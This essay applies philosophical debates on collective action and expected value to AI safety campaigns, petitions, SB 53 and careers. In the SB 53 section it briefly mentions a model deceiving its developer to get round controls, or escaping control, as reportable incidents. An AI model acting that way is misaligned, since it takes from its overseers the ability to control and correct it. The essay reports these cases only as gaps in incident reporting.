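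The scientists' letter of October 2026 had just over 400 signatures, but the signers could speak as experts. According to the Canadian news site BetaKit, they asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and to record every containment failure in reports that would eventually become public. One signer, the Toronto professor David Lie, said they drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and computer security. A security researcher who signs such a letter contributes more than one four-hundredth of its influence if a minister later calls to ask how the proposal would work.

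Both petitions pass Nefsky's test if a ban or a regulator could fail for lack of public or expert support. Before the letter appeared, Canada's AI minister had suggested an international board with some of the same tasks, but a suggestion is far from a working institution, so the letter could still help.

### Pledges that depend on other people

A conditional pledge sets a threshold openly. The campaign behind the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Its page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, promises to schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge. The organisers think large marches can be powerful but small ones can send the wrong message. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, the page's designer also doubts that small protests are worth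 the effort.

The condition lets someone who would cross the country for a huge march, but not a tiny one, pledge without risking a wasted journey. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for an international pause on advanced AI development, tells readers that because of the condition "you can be sure your presence will count".

That is only partly right. If 120,000 people pledge, the march will go ahead with or without any one of them. One person's pledge changes whether it happens only if exactly 99,999 others sign up. In Nefsky's sense, though, anyone who pledges while the total might still fall short could help. Their pledge is part of the reason the march happens if the total reaches 100,000, but does nothing towards a march if the total stalls at 30,000.

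Marchers in San Francisco in July 2026 demanded that the chief executive of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly did the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). Under this pledge, a single refusal releases all the other labs, so once the rest have agreed, the last lab makes a difference to whether anybody pauses. Almost none of the 100,000 marchers in Washington would have that kind of influence.

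### Freiman's challenge to campaigners

Some philosophers think that individuals have no duty to cut their own greenhouse gas emissions, because one person's emissions change nothing, but do have a duty to support better climate policy. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, for example, thinks people may enjoy a Sunday drive while they work to make such drives illegal. Freiman (2023) replies in *Is It All For Nothing?* that these positions are inconsistent, because political action is usually just as futile.

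Freiman's main evidence concerns voting. He too puts the chance of one vote deciding an American presidential election at roughly 1 in 60 million, and he adds that local elections, where one vote has better odds, can do little about a global problem. He accepts that protests may influence policy, but argues that one more protester makes no difference to whether they do. He would presumably say the same of someone who joined the *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which a coalition of American campaign groups scheduled for 20 October 2026.

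Political action can also be demanding. Voting takes minutes, but voting well means learning what the policies are, judging whether they would work and overcoming one's own political bias. Freiman cites a 2009 survey in which more Americans thought "cap and trade" was about regulating Wall Street than knew it was a system for limiting emissions.

Freiman then considers a case from Mark Budolfson, who holds much the same view as Sinnott-Armstrong. People are caught in a deadly stampede, and anyone who stops running will die. Each has a button, and if more than half of them press it, the stampede will end peacefully. It seems that they may keep running but ought to press the button. Freiman answers that pressing takes only a second, and that the case leaves out how likely one press is to matter. The case would resemble informed voting only if each person had to spend all Saturday pressing the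 button for a 1 in 60 million chance of stopping the stampede, and a duty to press would then look doubtful.

Budolfson also notes that a vote has some chance of tipping an election. But he rejects the parallel argument about emissions, arguing that it is permissible to accept a tiny risk of serious harm to others for an ordinary benefit. Freiman points out that this reasoning applies equally to a voter who spends the weekend at the beach. He adds that a licensed pilot may fly a helicopter for fun even though it could conceivably crash into a school.

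The challenge also applies to AI. Someone might keep paying for a chatbot because cancelling one subscription would not affect its maker, and then insist that everybody has a duty to sign a petition for regulation. Freiman's argument shows that this person needs to explain why the same reasoning does not excuse people from signing.

### How campaigners can reply

Freiman's conclusion is conditional, and he takes no position on whether the futility objection succeeds. A person could accept everything he says about consistency and still conclude that there is a duty to do both. His conclusion also concerns duties, so even if nobody is required to sign a petition, there may still be a reason to sign it.

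Nefsky's distinction between helping and making a difference weakens the objection itself. In one of Freiman's examples of futility, a town needs a levee against a flood, but you know that far too few people are helping to build it. Nefsky could agree that your work on the levee would be useless, because the outcome is already settled. A campaign whose result is still uncertain is different. If a protest would have been just as effective without you, as Freiman says, then you made no difference, which Nefsky's voters and water-carriers may readily admit. Freiman would need a further argument to show that you did not help.

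People who defend political action because it has a small chance of making a difference can instead question his examples. A pleasure flight endangers at most a few hundred people, so it is hard to infer from that case that an equally small chance of affecting everyone's fate is too small to matter.

Another weakness is that Freiman treats political action mainly as voting and attending protests, where one person joins a great many others. He says other kinds of action also tend to achieve little, but of these he examines only large protests. A constituent who explains a bill to a legislator's staff may be one of only five people to do so that month.

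### Posting and campaigning

This range of political action matters to Nye and colleagues because they think the most important question about collective action is which efforts to join. In one of their cases, voters elect a politician who promised action on the environment, but companies within the politician's coalition block it. A supporter could spend most of their free time complaining on social media and criticising other supporters, or they could join a campaign to lobby the politician and other decision-makers.

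Nye and colleagues think someone who supports an environmental policy has much stronger reason to campaign for it than to argue with strangers online. Campaigns are far more likely to get the policy adopted, and one more person is far more likely to help by joining a campaign than by criticising people online. Arguing with strangers may show the same concern for the environment and take as many hours. So the value of showing concern, or of doing one's share of the work, can explain why campaigning is better only if that value depends partly on what the work is likely to achieve.

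They add an example about where to volunteer in an election. A good candidate for governor has a commanding lead and plenty of staff, while several good candidates for lower offices are in close races and short of help. The governor's office is more important than any one of the others, but a volunteer should still choose a close race. People who considered only a cause's importance and its chance of success would join campaigns that already have enough support.

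For someone worried about AI, the case suggests looking for work that others have neglected. A person who has already signed the Statement on Superintelligence could spend twenty evenings urging strangers online to sign it, but would probably do better to spend them talking to members of a state committee that is about to consider an AI bill and has hardly heard from anyone except the companies. The advice is less clear when nobody knows which campaigns are close to succeeding, which is often true in AI policy.

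### When the weakest effort decides

Many rules target the least careful developer. Suppose that five companies could each build a system capable of causing a catastrophe, and that they score 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2 out of 10 for caution. A single release by the company that scores 2 could be enough to cause one. More caution at the company that scores 9 would do little to prevent this, which is one limit on what a single developer's restraint can achieve. A rule requiring every company to score at least 6 would raise only the lowest score, from 2 to 6.

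The rule works only if it applies to the least careful company. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it would not be useful for one country to ban further development on its own, because others would continue elsewhere until someone built machines substantially smarter than any human.

A careless company matters only if it has the chips, money and staff to build a dangerous system, and few do. If the leading developers all worked in one country, a ban there would probably delay the first such system, which might give other governments time to agree on a treaty. Prevention is therefore closer to one of Cornes's milder versions of the weakest-link model, in which the weakest effort counts most but the others still count.

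### One law and the people behind it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects certain employees who warn of serious risks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

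SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote and the legislature passed in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts to advise on a different approach. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, advocacy groups campaigned for the new bill, and Newsom signed it that September.

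The staff who drafted SB 1047 plausibly helped cause SB 53, because the veto of their bill led to the experts' report, which shaped the later law. Hardly any of them could have foreseen this, and in late 2024 they might have thought their work had achieved nothing. Nobody can say with confidence whether California would have passed a similar law without them.

SB 53 needed 41 of the 80 votes in the Assembly and 21 of the 40 in the Senate, and it passed both houses comfortably. No single legislator's vote changed the result, but each could help, at least until the result was certain. Newsom's signature probably did change the result, because the legislature can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house and almost never does.

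Drafting a law is closer to the weakest effort, because one poor clause can undo the work of several good ones. Companies have to report only what the law defines as a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model could therefore escape its developer's control, hurt nobody, and fall outside both provisions, and the company would not have to report it, however strict the reporting deadline. The October letter calls for reports on every containment failure, which would close this gap.

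An official drafting a rule on incident reports might shorten the deadline from 15 days to 10, but that may add little if the definition of an incident leaves out most near misses. A better definition could make the whole reporting system more useful. If the official moved to another job, a colleague might notice the same gap, or might copy California's wording.

After a law passes, other people have to make it work. Staff at the Office of Emergency Services have to read the incident reports and recognise patterns, which gets easier as reports accumulate. But if a company conceals an incident, one employee may be enough to expose it. If ten colleagues know about it, each may hope that somebody else will report it.

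## How strong the reason to join is

Nefsky's test only separates acts that could help from acts that could not. Signing a petition, which takes a minute, and pursuing a career in safety research, which takes up most of a working life, could both pass it. To decide whether an act is worth the time and effort, a person also needs to know how strong the reason for it is.

Nefsky's 2017 paper suggests that three things affect this. As Nye and colleagues set them out, the reason to help is stronger:

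- the more good the outcome would do;
- the larger the part the act would play in bringing it about;
- the more "up in the air" the outcome is, meaning the closer its chances are to 50–50.

Preventing an AI catastrophe would do an enormous amount of good, and a year of research plausibly contributes more to that than a signature does. The reason to join is stronger when the effort's chance of success is near 50–50, because an effort that is almost certain to succeed will probably do so without you, and one that is almost certain to fail will probably produce no success for you to have helped with.

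On Nefsky's account, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 95 percent both have a weaker reason to join than someone who puts it at 50 percent, if the stakes and the size of their contributions are the same. This is because both chances are far from even. She gives no formula, so it is unclear how much weaker their reasons are, and very high stakes could make up for the difference.

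The strength of an optimist's reason to join also depends on why they think the risk is low. Suppose they think it is 1 percent because thousands of people are working on safety, and would be 40 percent if all those people stopped. Their reason to join is weak now, but if many of those people left, the odds would move closer to even and the reason would grow stronger. An optimist who thinks AI systems will never be powerful enough to do much damage has a weak reason whatever the others do.

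Closeness to 50–50 is only a rough guide, though. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis 2022) gives the example of airline safety. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis estimates that an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. A safe landing is therefore nearly certain, yet pilots rehearse engine failures and hardly anyone thinks this is a waste of time. Cutting a risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent saves as many lives on average as cutting it from 50 percent to 49.9 percent.

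### An example with 1,001 people

Suppose you and 1,000 others could each contribute to an effort that succeeds if at least 501 of you do. The others decide independently, and each contributes with probability *p*.

Your contribution is pivotal if exactly 500 of the others contribute, because the effort then fails without you and succeeds with you. The probability of this is

P(pivotal) = C(1000, 500) × *p*⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰

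C(1000, 500) is the number of ways to choose 500 people out of 1,000. The rest of the formula is the probability that those 500 contribute and the other 500 do not. If *p* is 0.5, the answer is about 2.5 percent.

You help if you contribute and the effort succeeds, which requires at least 500 of the others to contribute. The probability that enough of them do is the sum of the probabilities that exactly 500, exactly 501, and so on up to 1,000 contribute. When *p* is 0.5, this is about 51 percent.

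Your contribution raises the effort's chance of success from 48.7 percent to 51.3 percent. The 2.5 percent is the size of this increase, calculated before rounding. The 51 percent is the chance that you will be one of the people who bring about the success.

| Chance that each other person contributes | Chance that you are pivotal | Chance that you help |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.017% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 51% |
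| 55% | 0.017% | 99.9% |

When *p* drops from 50 to 45 percent, the others fall about fifty contributions short on average, and your chance of being pivotal is about 150 times smaller. At 55 percent, your chance of being pivotal is just as small, but you are almost certain to help because the effort is almost certain to succeed. If only the chance of helping counted, people would have the strongest reason to join the efforts most likely to succeed without them. Nefsky's point about 50–50 corrects for this.

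The table assumes that you know exactly how likely the others are to contribute. If you know only that *p* is between 45 and 55 percent, with every value equally likely, your chance of being pivotal is about 1 percent. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, your chance is 1 in 1,001. Both results fit a rule of thumb Lewis cites for elections, which puts the chance of casting the deciding vote between 1/*N* and 10/*N*, where *N* is the number of voters, depending on how close the election looks. So someone who isn't sure what the others will do is much more likely to be pivotal than someone who knows that the effort will probably fall well short.

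### Two ways to measure a contribution

"The size of the part an act plays" could mean two things. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, argues that causation does not come in degrees, but that several causes of one effect can contribute to it to different degrees. He also traces two traditions of thinking about causes to David Hume. In 1748 Hume defined a cause as something regularly followed by its effect, and then, as though it were the same idea, as something without which the effect would never have existed.

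Nye and colleagues use a distinction from Kaiserman's later work that roughly follows this division. A dependence measure is how much the outcome depends on the act, which before the event means how much the act raises the outcome's probability. A production measure is the act's share of the causes that together produce the outcome, whether or not the other causes would have been enough without it. If a thousand equally influential activists bring about a political decision, each has a one-thousandth share.

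In the example with 1,001 people, the two measures favor joining different efforts. When *p* is 50 percent, your contribution raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. Your share in producing a success would be about 1 in 513, which falls to about 0.1 percent after allowing for the chance of failure. When *p* rises to 55 percent, the dependence measure drops to 0.017 percentage points, while the production measure rises to about 0.18 percent. Someone who used only the production measure would therefore prefer to join the effort that was already very likely to succeed.

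Nye and colleagues test the measures on a case they call Antidote Distribution. Somebody has poisoned two people. Hardy Victim needs one dart of antidote to survive, and Vulnerable Victim needs two. You and two other rescuers have one dart each. One rescuer has just fired at Hardy Victim and the other at Vulnerable Victim, and your dart will arrive at the same moment as theirs. By the production measure, you would contribute more by firing at Hardy Victim, because one dart is all he needs but only half of what Vulnerable Victim needs. But you should obviously fire at Vulnerable Victim, who will otherwise die.

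This is a good objection to the production measure, but it does not yet count against Nefsky's account. Hardy Victim will survive because another dart is already on its way, so your dart would be superfluous by Nefsky's test. Her account also sensibly implies that the election volunteer should choose a close race over a safe one. The dependence measure supports this choice because an extra volunteer is more likely to change the result of a close race, and Nefsky can support it because a close race is nearer to 50–50.

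### Organising the day shift or the night shift

Nefsky's account and theirs do differ on another of their cases. You want to help unionise a workplace and have to choose between the day shift and the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers. Three of its workers will come forward if the state passes a bill that makes childcare cheaper, and none will if it doesn't. The bill has a 50 percent chance of passing. The night shift needs four organisers, and you have a 50 percent chance of persuading three workers there to join you.

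On the day shift, you would make no difference. If the bill passes, there are enough organisers without you, and if it fails, you are the only one. On the night shift, there is a 50 percent chance that you will be the fourth organiser and the shift will unionise because of you. The night shift is clearly the better choice.

Nye and colleagues argue that Nefsky's three factors cannot explain why. The two unions would do about the same amount of good. Each shift has a 50 percent chance of success if you join it, and if it succeeds, you would be one of four organisers. Both efforts could also fail partly for lack of organisers, so your work passes her test either way. The only relevant difference is that your joining might change the outcome on the night shift but cannot on the day shift.

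Something similar can happen in AI safety, although a defender of Nefsky could call the case contrived because organisers rarely know that their helpers will arrive all together or not at all. A research group might have applied for a large grant that would let it hire everyone it needs, and be far too small to finish the project otherwise. A volunteer could see the 50 percent chance of success and conclude that this is an ideal place to help, but the group would have no use for one more person whether or not it got the grant.

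Nye and colleagues conclude from such cases that the strength of a reason to contribute must be proportional to the contribution's expected benefits. A person choosing between efforts needs to know how much good each would do if it succeeded and how much a contribution would help it succeed. Nye and colleagues argue that the right measure of that help is the contribution's chance of making a difference. Multiplying that chance by the good at stake gives the contribution's expected benefits.

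Nye and colleagues still allow that a vote for a winning candidate helps, to a degree that depends on how easily it could have decided the result. A voter can truthfully say that the vote has a good chance of helping to a very small degree, and Nye and colleagues suspect that many people will find this a better reason to vote than a minute chance of deciding the election. But the reason must be equally strong under either description.

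This seems right as advice about which effort to join. The researcher choosing between two alignment teams should care a great deal about which one is short of people. It is a separate question whether a person has any reason to help when they have no chance of making a difference.

### Asker's objection and the reply from progress

Nefsky objects to expected value partly because the reasons it supplies can be so weak that a little extra comfort or convenience would outweigh them. The philosopher A. S. Asker, whose 2023 critique Nye and colleagues draw on, replies that reasons based on helping can be just as weak, and that Nefsky's own three factors show why.

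Asker considers someone who refuses to buy chicken in the hope that factory farms will close. Legislators might close the farms whatever shoppers do. If shoppers play a part, other things will also have to go right, since producers could find new customers or cheaper methods. Too few shoppers may also give up chicken in time. The refusal therefore has a small chance of making a small contribution, and a person could easily decide that enjoying a chicken dinner matters more.

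Someone who signs a petition on AI is in much the same position. A government might act only after a frightening accident, whether or not there was a petition, and a law in one country might do little good without similar laws elsewhere.

Nefsky can reply that a useful act makes progress towards the outcome, even if the outcome never happens. Someone who pours a pint into the cart brings every thirsty man one drop closer to relief. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, says that voters who see their votes as progress of this kind are right about something important.

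Asker answers that people who rely on expected value can talk about progress too, because any act with a chance of making a difference makes success more likely. Asker also doubts that progress by itself gives us much reason to act. If an act matters because of what it can do for the outcome, the reason to do it should be weaker when it will probably do very little.

The reply from progress is most convincing where partial progress has value. Half a pint of water relieves some thirst, and a method that detects hidden aims in only some AI models could still prevent an accident. But a failed campaign for a ban does not produce a partial ban. Some of the signatures it gathered may make the next campaign easier, but expected value would already include that further chance of success.

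### Whether expected value is enough

If the strength of a reason depends on expected benefits, it matters whether one person's expected benefits are ever large enough. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, thinks they usually are. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 leads the butcher to order another crate. A shopper who has no idea how many chickens the butcher has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25. On average, that is one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time.

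Budolfson denies that one person's expected effect must equal the average effect. Supply chains have buffers, such as spare stock and waste, that absorb small changes in demand. Someone who knows about them may be fairly sure that the next threshold is far away. The example with 1,001 people shows that he is right about the arithmetic. An equal share of the credit for one success would be about 0.1 percent. Your chance of making the difference is 25 times that share at *p* = 50 percent, but only a sixth of it at 45 percent.

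Philosophers who defend expected value reply that people seldom know enough to be in the unlucky position. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Richard Chappell points out that Budolfson's argument needs consumption to be stable or predictable. A shopper deciding whether to join a social movement to change what people buy should be quite unsure how many others will join. The point applies even more to AI, because nobody has a long record of past AI campaigns to use in predicting the next one.

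Chappell adds in *When is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) that the strongest arguments against acting alone tend to count equally against acting as a group. If the buffers are too large for any realistic number of shoppers to overcome, the group has no reason to act either, so there is no puzzle about why one member should.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that expected value cannot settle every case. It fails when the sums involve infinities, and some collective problems have no threshold at which one more contribution makes the outcome better. But he argues that consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences, can still generally require them to do their part. He also thinks people rarely have the detailed knowledge that would make their expected effect negligible.

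Nefsky's deeper objection is that some cases have no thresholds at all. If one drop of water can never affect how thirsty a man feels, then the chance that a pint makes a difference is zero, however much is at stake. Barnett's *No Free Lunch* argues against this with an example. Ten thousand equally thirsty travellers stand on a staircase of ten thousand steps, one on each step. Each step has a canteen, which holds one drop on the first step, two on the second, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The traveller on the bottom step suggests that everybody else move down one step while she goes to the top.

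If a single drop never matters, her plan harms nobody, because each of the others loses only one drop. It also relieves her thirst almost completely, so it should reduce total suffering. Yet there is still one traveller on each step with the same canteens as before, and it is hard to believe that rearranging identical people has made things better. If they repeated the move ten thousand times, they would all return to where they started, supposedly with less suffering every time. Barnett concludes that one drop must be able to make a difference. Parfit's argument with the thousand pints adds drops to one person's water until the thirst has gone, but Barnett's does not.

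Barnett's argument is persuasive, but the case for AI safety work does not depend on it. Thirst eases gradually, whereas an AI catastrophe either happens by 2040 or doesn't, so some amount of protection must be just enough to prevent it, even if nobody knows how much. The difficulty is estimating how likely one person is to supply the last part of that amount.

### When expected value asks too much

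Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, argues that expected value reasoning faces a problem even if the calculation favours acting. In one example, Ms. Lavish flies constantly, heats an indoor pool and takes her SUV out every Sunday for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, goes nearly everywhere on foot, by bike or by public transport, and occasionally drives to the woods to go hiking. If one of Green's drives produces the same emissions as one of Lavish's and gives about as much pleasure, the two drives have the same expected harms and benefits. The calculation then implies either that both drives are wrong, which seems much too harsh on Green, or that both are permissible, in which case the same reasoning justifies Lavish's drive every Sunday.

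Nye and colleagues reply that having the most reason to do something is different from having a duty to do it. Green may have slightly more reason to stay at home and still deserve no blame for going. They point out that Nefsky herself separates the strongest reason from what morality requires, so she can hardly object when others do the same.

The same problem could become much worse when the future of humanity is at stake. Suppose a career in AI safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 10 in a million, and the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The career then saves 80,000 lives on average, or eight lives a day over forty years of 250 working days. A researcher who accepted these figures, and who thought that people must always do whatever has the highest expected value, could never take a day off. The sensible response is to accept that the researcher has a strong reason to work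 but deny that such a reason always creates a duty. The example also gives a reason to ask where the 10 in a million came from.

### The argument about Pascal's mugging

Some people distrust the calculation because it multiplies a tiny chance by an enormous stake. They call it a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However much you doubt the stranger, the promised reward could be big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

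Whether AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that *you* avert the catastrophe. Defenders of the work often answer that it can't be a Pascal's mugging because the risk of catastrophe is high. Thornley (2026) explains why this is a mistake in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says that he can make it land heads in return for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50 percent, but the offer is still a mugging, because there is practically no chance that giving him your wallet will change anything.

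In the comments, another reader defended the original answer, saying that people usually give it when the question is what a government or society should do. The reader argued that if the risk is high, a government can probably do something about it. Thornley accepted this, but replied that one person deciding on a career cannot assume that they can do something about a risk just because it is high.

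Thornley thinks AI safety work passes the test. He says that the situation is still fluid, and that his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Being that close is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hundreds of millions of people could probably say something similar, and they cannot all have a good chance of changing what a president does about AI. But he only needs to show that his readers' chance is far better than the stranger's, which is plausible.

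Lewis suggests a rough limit, noting that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks and consider this prudent. He adds that almost any precaution can look pointless if it is divided finely enough. He estimates that failing to look both ways once before crossing a road carries perhaps an 8 in a million risk of serious injury, but nobody concludes that looking is pointless, because the risks add up over a lifetime. Another commenter on Thornley's post made a similar point about groups. If many small efforts would together cut the risk substantially, but everyone followed a rule of ignoring tiny chances, nobody would make those efforts.

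A reader of Lewis's post proposed that even much smaller chances are worth acting on if they rest on good evidence, as estimates for elections and asteroid strikes do. On this view, the suspicious cases are those where someone has more or less made up the number, which could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Estimates of one person's effect

Several people have published estimates of how much one person working on AI safety lowers the risk. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses three simple models and measures the reduction in "microdooms", which are one-in-a-million chances of an existential catastrophe. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* assumes a total reduction in risk from the whole field and divides that reduction by the number of researchers. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a first-year student at the University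 of Pennsylvania tries to work out whether the career is worthwhile even on sceptical assumptions.

The last two posts give their results in years of life and in dollars. The table converts them into the chance that one person prevents a catastrophe.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Chance per million |
|---|---|---|
| *Microdooms*, steady returns | Growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 cuts the risk by 10 percentage points | 10 |
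| *Microdooms*, diminishing returns | A field of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 points; it now has 350 people | 49 |
| *Microdooms*, unequal talent | The 350 people already cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 31 for the median person |
| *Estimates*, central case | There is a 50% chance that 2,500 researchers cut the risk by 5 points | 10 |
| *Estimates*, cautious case | There is a 1% chance that 10,000 researchers cut the risk by 1 point | 0.01 |
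| *Expected value*, student's estimate | The risk is 0.75%, each doubling of research cuts it by a twentieth, and 30% of the student's work would not happen otherwise | About 0.04 |

The highest estimate is about 5,000 times the lowest. Nobody knows how to measure how much safety research reduces the risk, so the authors assumed a figure for the whole field and calculated one person's share of it. The student says they are least confident in the assumed benefit of doubling the research, and they also had to guess how easily safety workers can be replaced.

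Dividing the field's effect by the number of people in it can also mislead a newcomer because, as a reader points out in the comments on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, it gives the average effect rather than the effect of adding one more person. If the best projects already have people working on them, a newcomer will probably add less than the average. The diminishing-returns model is meant to allow for this, but its result depends heavily on the size of the field. More recent counts range from about 1,100 to about 2,000 people, and using 2,000 instead of 350 lowers the model's result from 49 in a million to about 9.

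Estimates like the student's can change greatly when one input is corrected. The post attributed the 0.75 percent risk to Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25 percent. Using that figure and changing nothing else raises the student's chance of preventing a catastrophe from about 1 in 26 million to about 1 in 800,000. The student added a warning at the top of the post but left the text unchanged, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

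Most of the estimates are above Lewis's limit of one in a million, and the most cautious are well below it. Even the student's original figure, multiplied by the 90 billion present and future people the post counts as at stake, comes to about 3,400 lives. That would be a strong reason to take the job if the figure were reliable. Since it isn't, it would be a mistake to use these estimates to rank a career in AI safety against, say, giving to a malaria charity with good evidence behind it. They better support the more modest conclusion that a suitable person's chance of making a difference is probably not small enough to ignore.

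### Chances of making things worse

All these estimates leave out the possibility of doing harm. A commenter on Thornley's post objected that small chances of averting a catastrophe come with small chances of causing one. The commenter thought that most people in the field believe some respected projects are making a catastrophe more likely, and that they disagree only about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone going into AI safety should consider both chances.

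If a project has a 10 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 4 in a million chance of causing one, it lowers the risk by 6 in a million overall. If the chances are equal, the project has no expected benefit, however high the stakes. Nefsky applies the same reasoning to the philosopher John Broome's argument that one car journey could affect a distant storm, because the atmosphere is so sensitive to tiny disturbances. She answers that the journey is no more likely to make the storm worse than to make it milder, so the chances cancel out.

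Safety work is meant to reduce the danger, so its good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. But a reader of the student's post believed that much past safety research had done net harm by making AI systems easier to sell and so speeding up their development. The student suggested adding a 10 percent chance that safety work raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. That would reduce the expected benefit by only a fifth, but nobody knows whether 10 percent is the right figure. The reader thought it was more important to understand what had gone wrong than to adjust the numbers, and advised people not to start a career in AI safety until they could explain why earlier work had done harm and how they would avoid doing the same.

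## Whether helping is a reason when the result stays the same

If a person's work has some chance of averting a catastrophe, expected value can explain why they should do it. If their work has no such chance, the catastrophe gives them a reason to join the effort to prevent it only if being able to help, in Nefsky's sense, is itself a reason, which several philosophers doubt.

### Pouring water beside machines

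In a case Fanciullo calls One Mechanism, you stand alone beside the water cart with your pint. A machine next to the cart will release either 9,999 pints into it or nothing. The chance that the machine releases its water is the same as the chance, in the original case, that enough other people would pour in theirs.

Pouring your pint seems pointless. If the machine releases its water, nobody will notice your extra drop, and if it doesn't, one pint shared among ten thousand men won't relieve anyone. Yet pouring it seems to pass Nefsky's test. The men could get relief or fail to get it, and if they fail, a lack of water in the cart will be part of the reason.

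A defender of Nefsky can point out that her test concerns a lack of *acts*. A machine doesn't act, so if it releases nothing, the men go thirsty because there is too little water, not because too few other people poured. Your pint would then be superfluous by her test, as it seems to be.

Fanciullo changes the case to block this reply. In 9,999 Mechanisms, each machine holds a single pint and is as likely to release it as the person it replaces. The reply about acts implies that your pint is superfluous here too, although it would have the same effect as it would if the other pints came from people. Fanciullo is somewhat less inclined to think you can help here than in the original case, but he finds it hard to believe that you have no reason at all.

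In Raised Stakes, everyone on Earth except you is in the desert and will die without enough water. You and the machines hold equal shares of a supply that contains one pint per person. Your share is roughly 800,000 pints, which is still only about a drop for each person. If only acts count, you have no reason to pour, even though humanity's survival depends on how much water goes into the cart.

A defender of the helping account therefore has to say either that your reason to pour is just as good when the other contributors are machines as when they are people, or that it depends on who the other contributors are. But who they are seems to have nothing to do with what your water can achieve.

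Fanciullo supports his side with a smaller example. Two people each need slightly more than half a pint, and you and one other contributor have a pint each. It plainly doesn't matter whether the other contributor is a person or a machine. But the two people need both pints, so yours makes a difference whenever the other one goes in. The example therefore doesn't show whether the other contributor's identity matters when your pint makes no difference.

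It is better to treat machines and people alike, and to explain in another way why helping seems pointless in One Mechanism. With 9,999 separate machines, the cart could receive any amount of water, and your pint would be one of many equal contributions to the men's relief. A single large machine leaves the cart with either plenty of water or almost none, and one pint doesn't bring the men any nearer to relief. Nefsky's test doesn't account for this difference, so a defender would have to add to it.

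Intuitions about these cases are also less stable than the argument requires. In his later paper, *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, Fanciullo finds it almost as clear that you have no reason to pour beside 9,999 machines as that you have none beside one.

### When the other contributors are AI systems

AI agents already do a growing share of safety research, so the choice has practical consequences. Imagine an alignment team of eight people and seventy-two AI agents that has the same chance of success as a team of eighty people. Even if only human acts counted, each of the eight could pass Nefsky's test, because the effort might fail partly for lack of human work. Now suppose that AI agents replace seven of the eight people, one by one, and the team's chances stay the same. It would be odd if the last person's reason to keep working disappeared when the seventh colleague left.

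Someone could reply that AI agents do act, since they plan, choose between methods and report on what they did. Others think that acting requires intentions and that AI systems have none. A researcher shouldn't have to settle that dispute to know whether there is a point in testing a model for hidden aims. If a missing test leads to a catastrophe, it does so regardless of whether a person or an AI agent would have run the test.

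How the AI agents fail matters more than whether they act. If a thousand agents share a blind spot, they are more like the one large machine than like 9,999 small ones. A person who checks in a different way might catch what they miss, and that chance of making a difference is a reason to help even without Nefsky's account.

### Whether the others intend to help

Fanciullo has one more version of the desert case, Slips on Water. The other 9,999 contributors are people again, but they don't care about the thirsty men and none of them intends to pour. They are standing on a slippery floor, and each has a good chance of falling and spilling a pint into the cart. The odds of relief are the same as before.

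Fanciullo thinks your reason to pour looks about as doubtful in this case as in the case with the machines. But if an accidental spill counts as an act, your pint passes Nefsky's test only in this case. He concludes that if the other contributors matter, they matter because of what they intend. Nefsky could require the acts to be intentional, but she would then have to explain why other people's intentions affect what your pint can do.

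Her defenders can avoid this by separating two reasons. You have the same reason to help in all these cases except One Mechanism. When the others are willing people, you also have a reason to cooperate with them, which explains why the original case seems a little stronger.

In his later paper, Fanciullo treats cooperation as the whole solution. Each person should intend to pour if, and only if, enough particular others have the same intention. Suppose 9,000 people have formed this intention about one another and know it. If you drop out, the others' condition is no longer met and nobody pours, so each of the 9,000 makes a difference.

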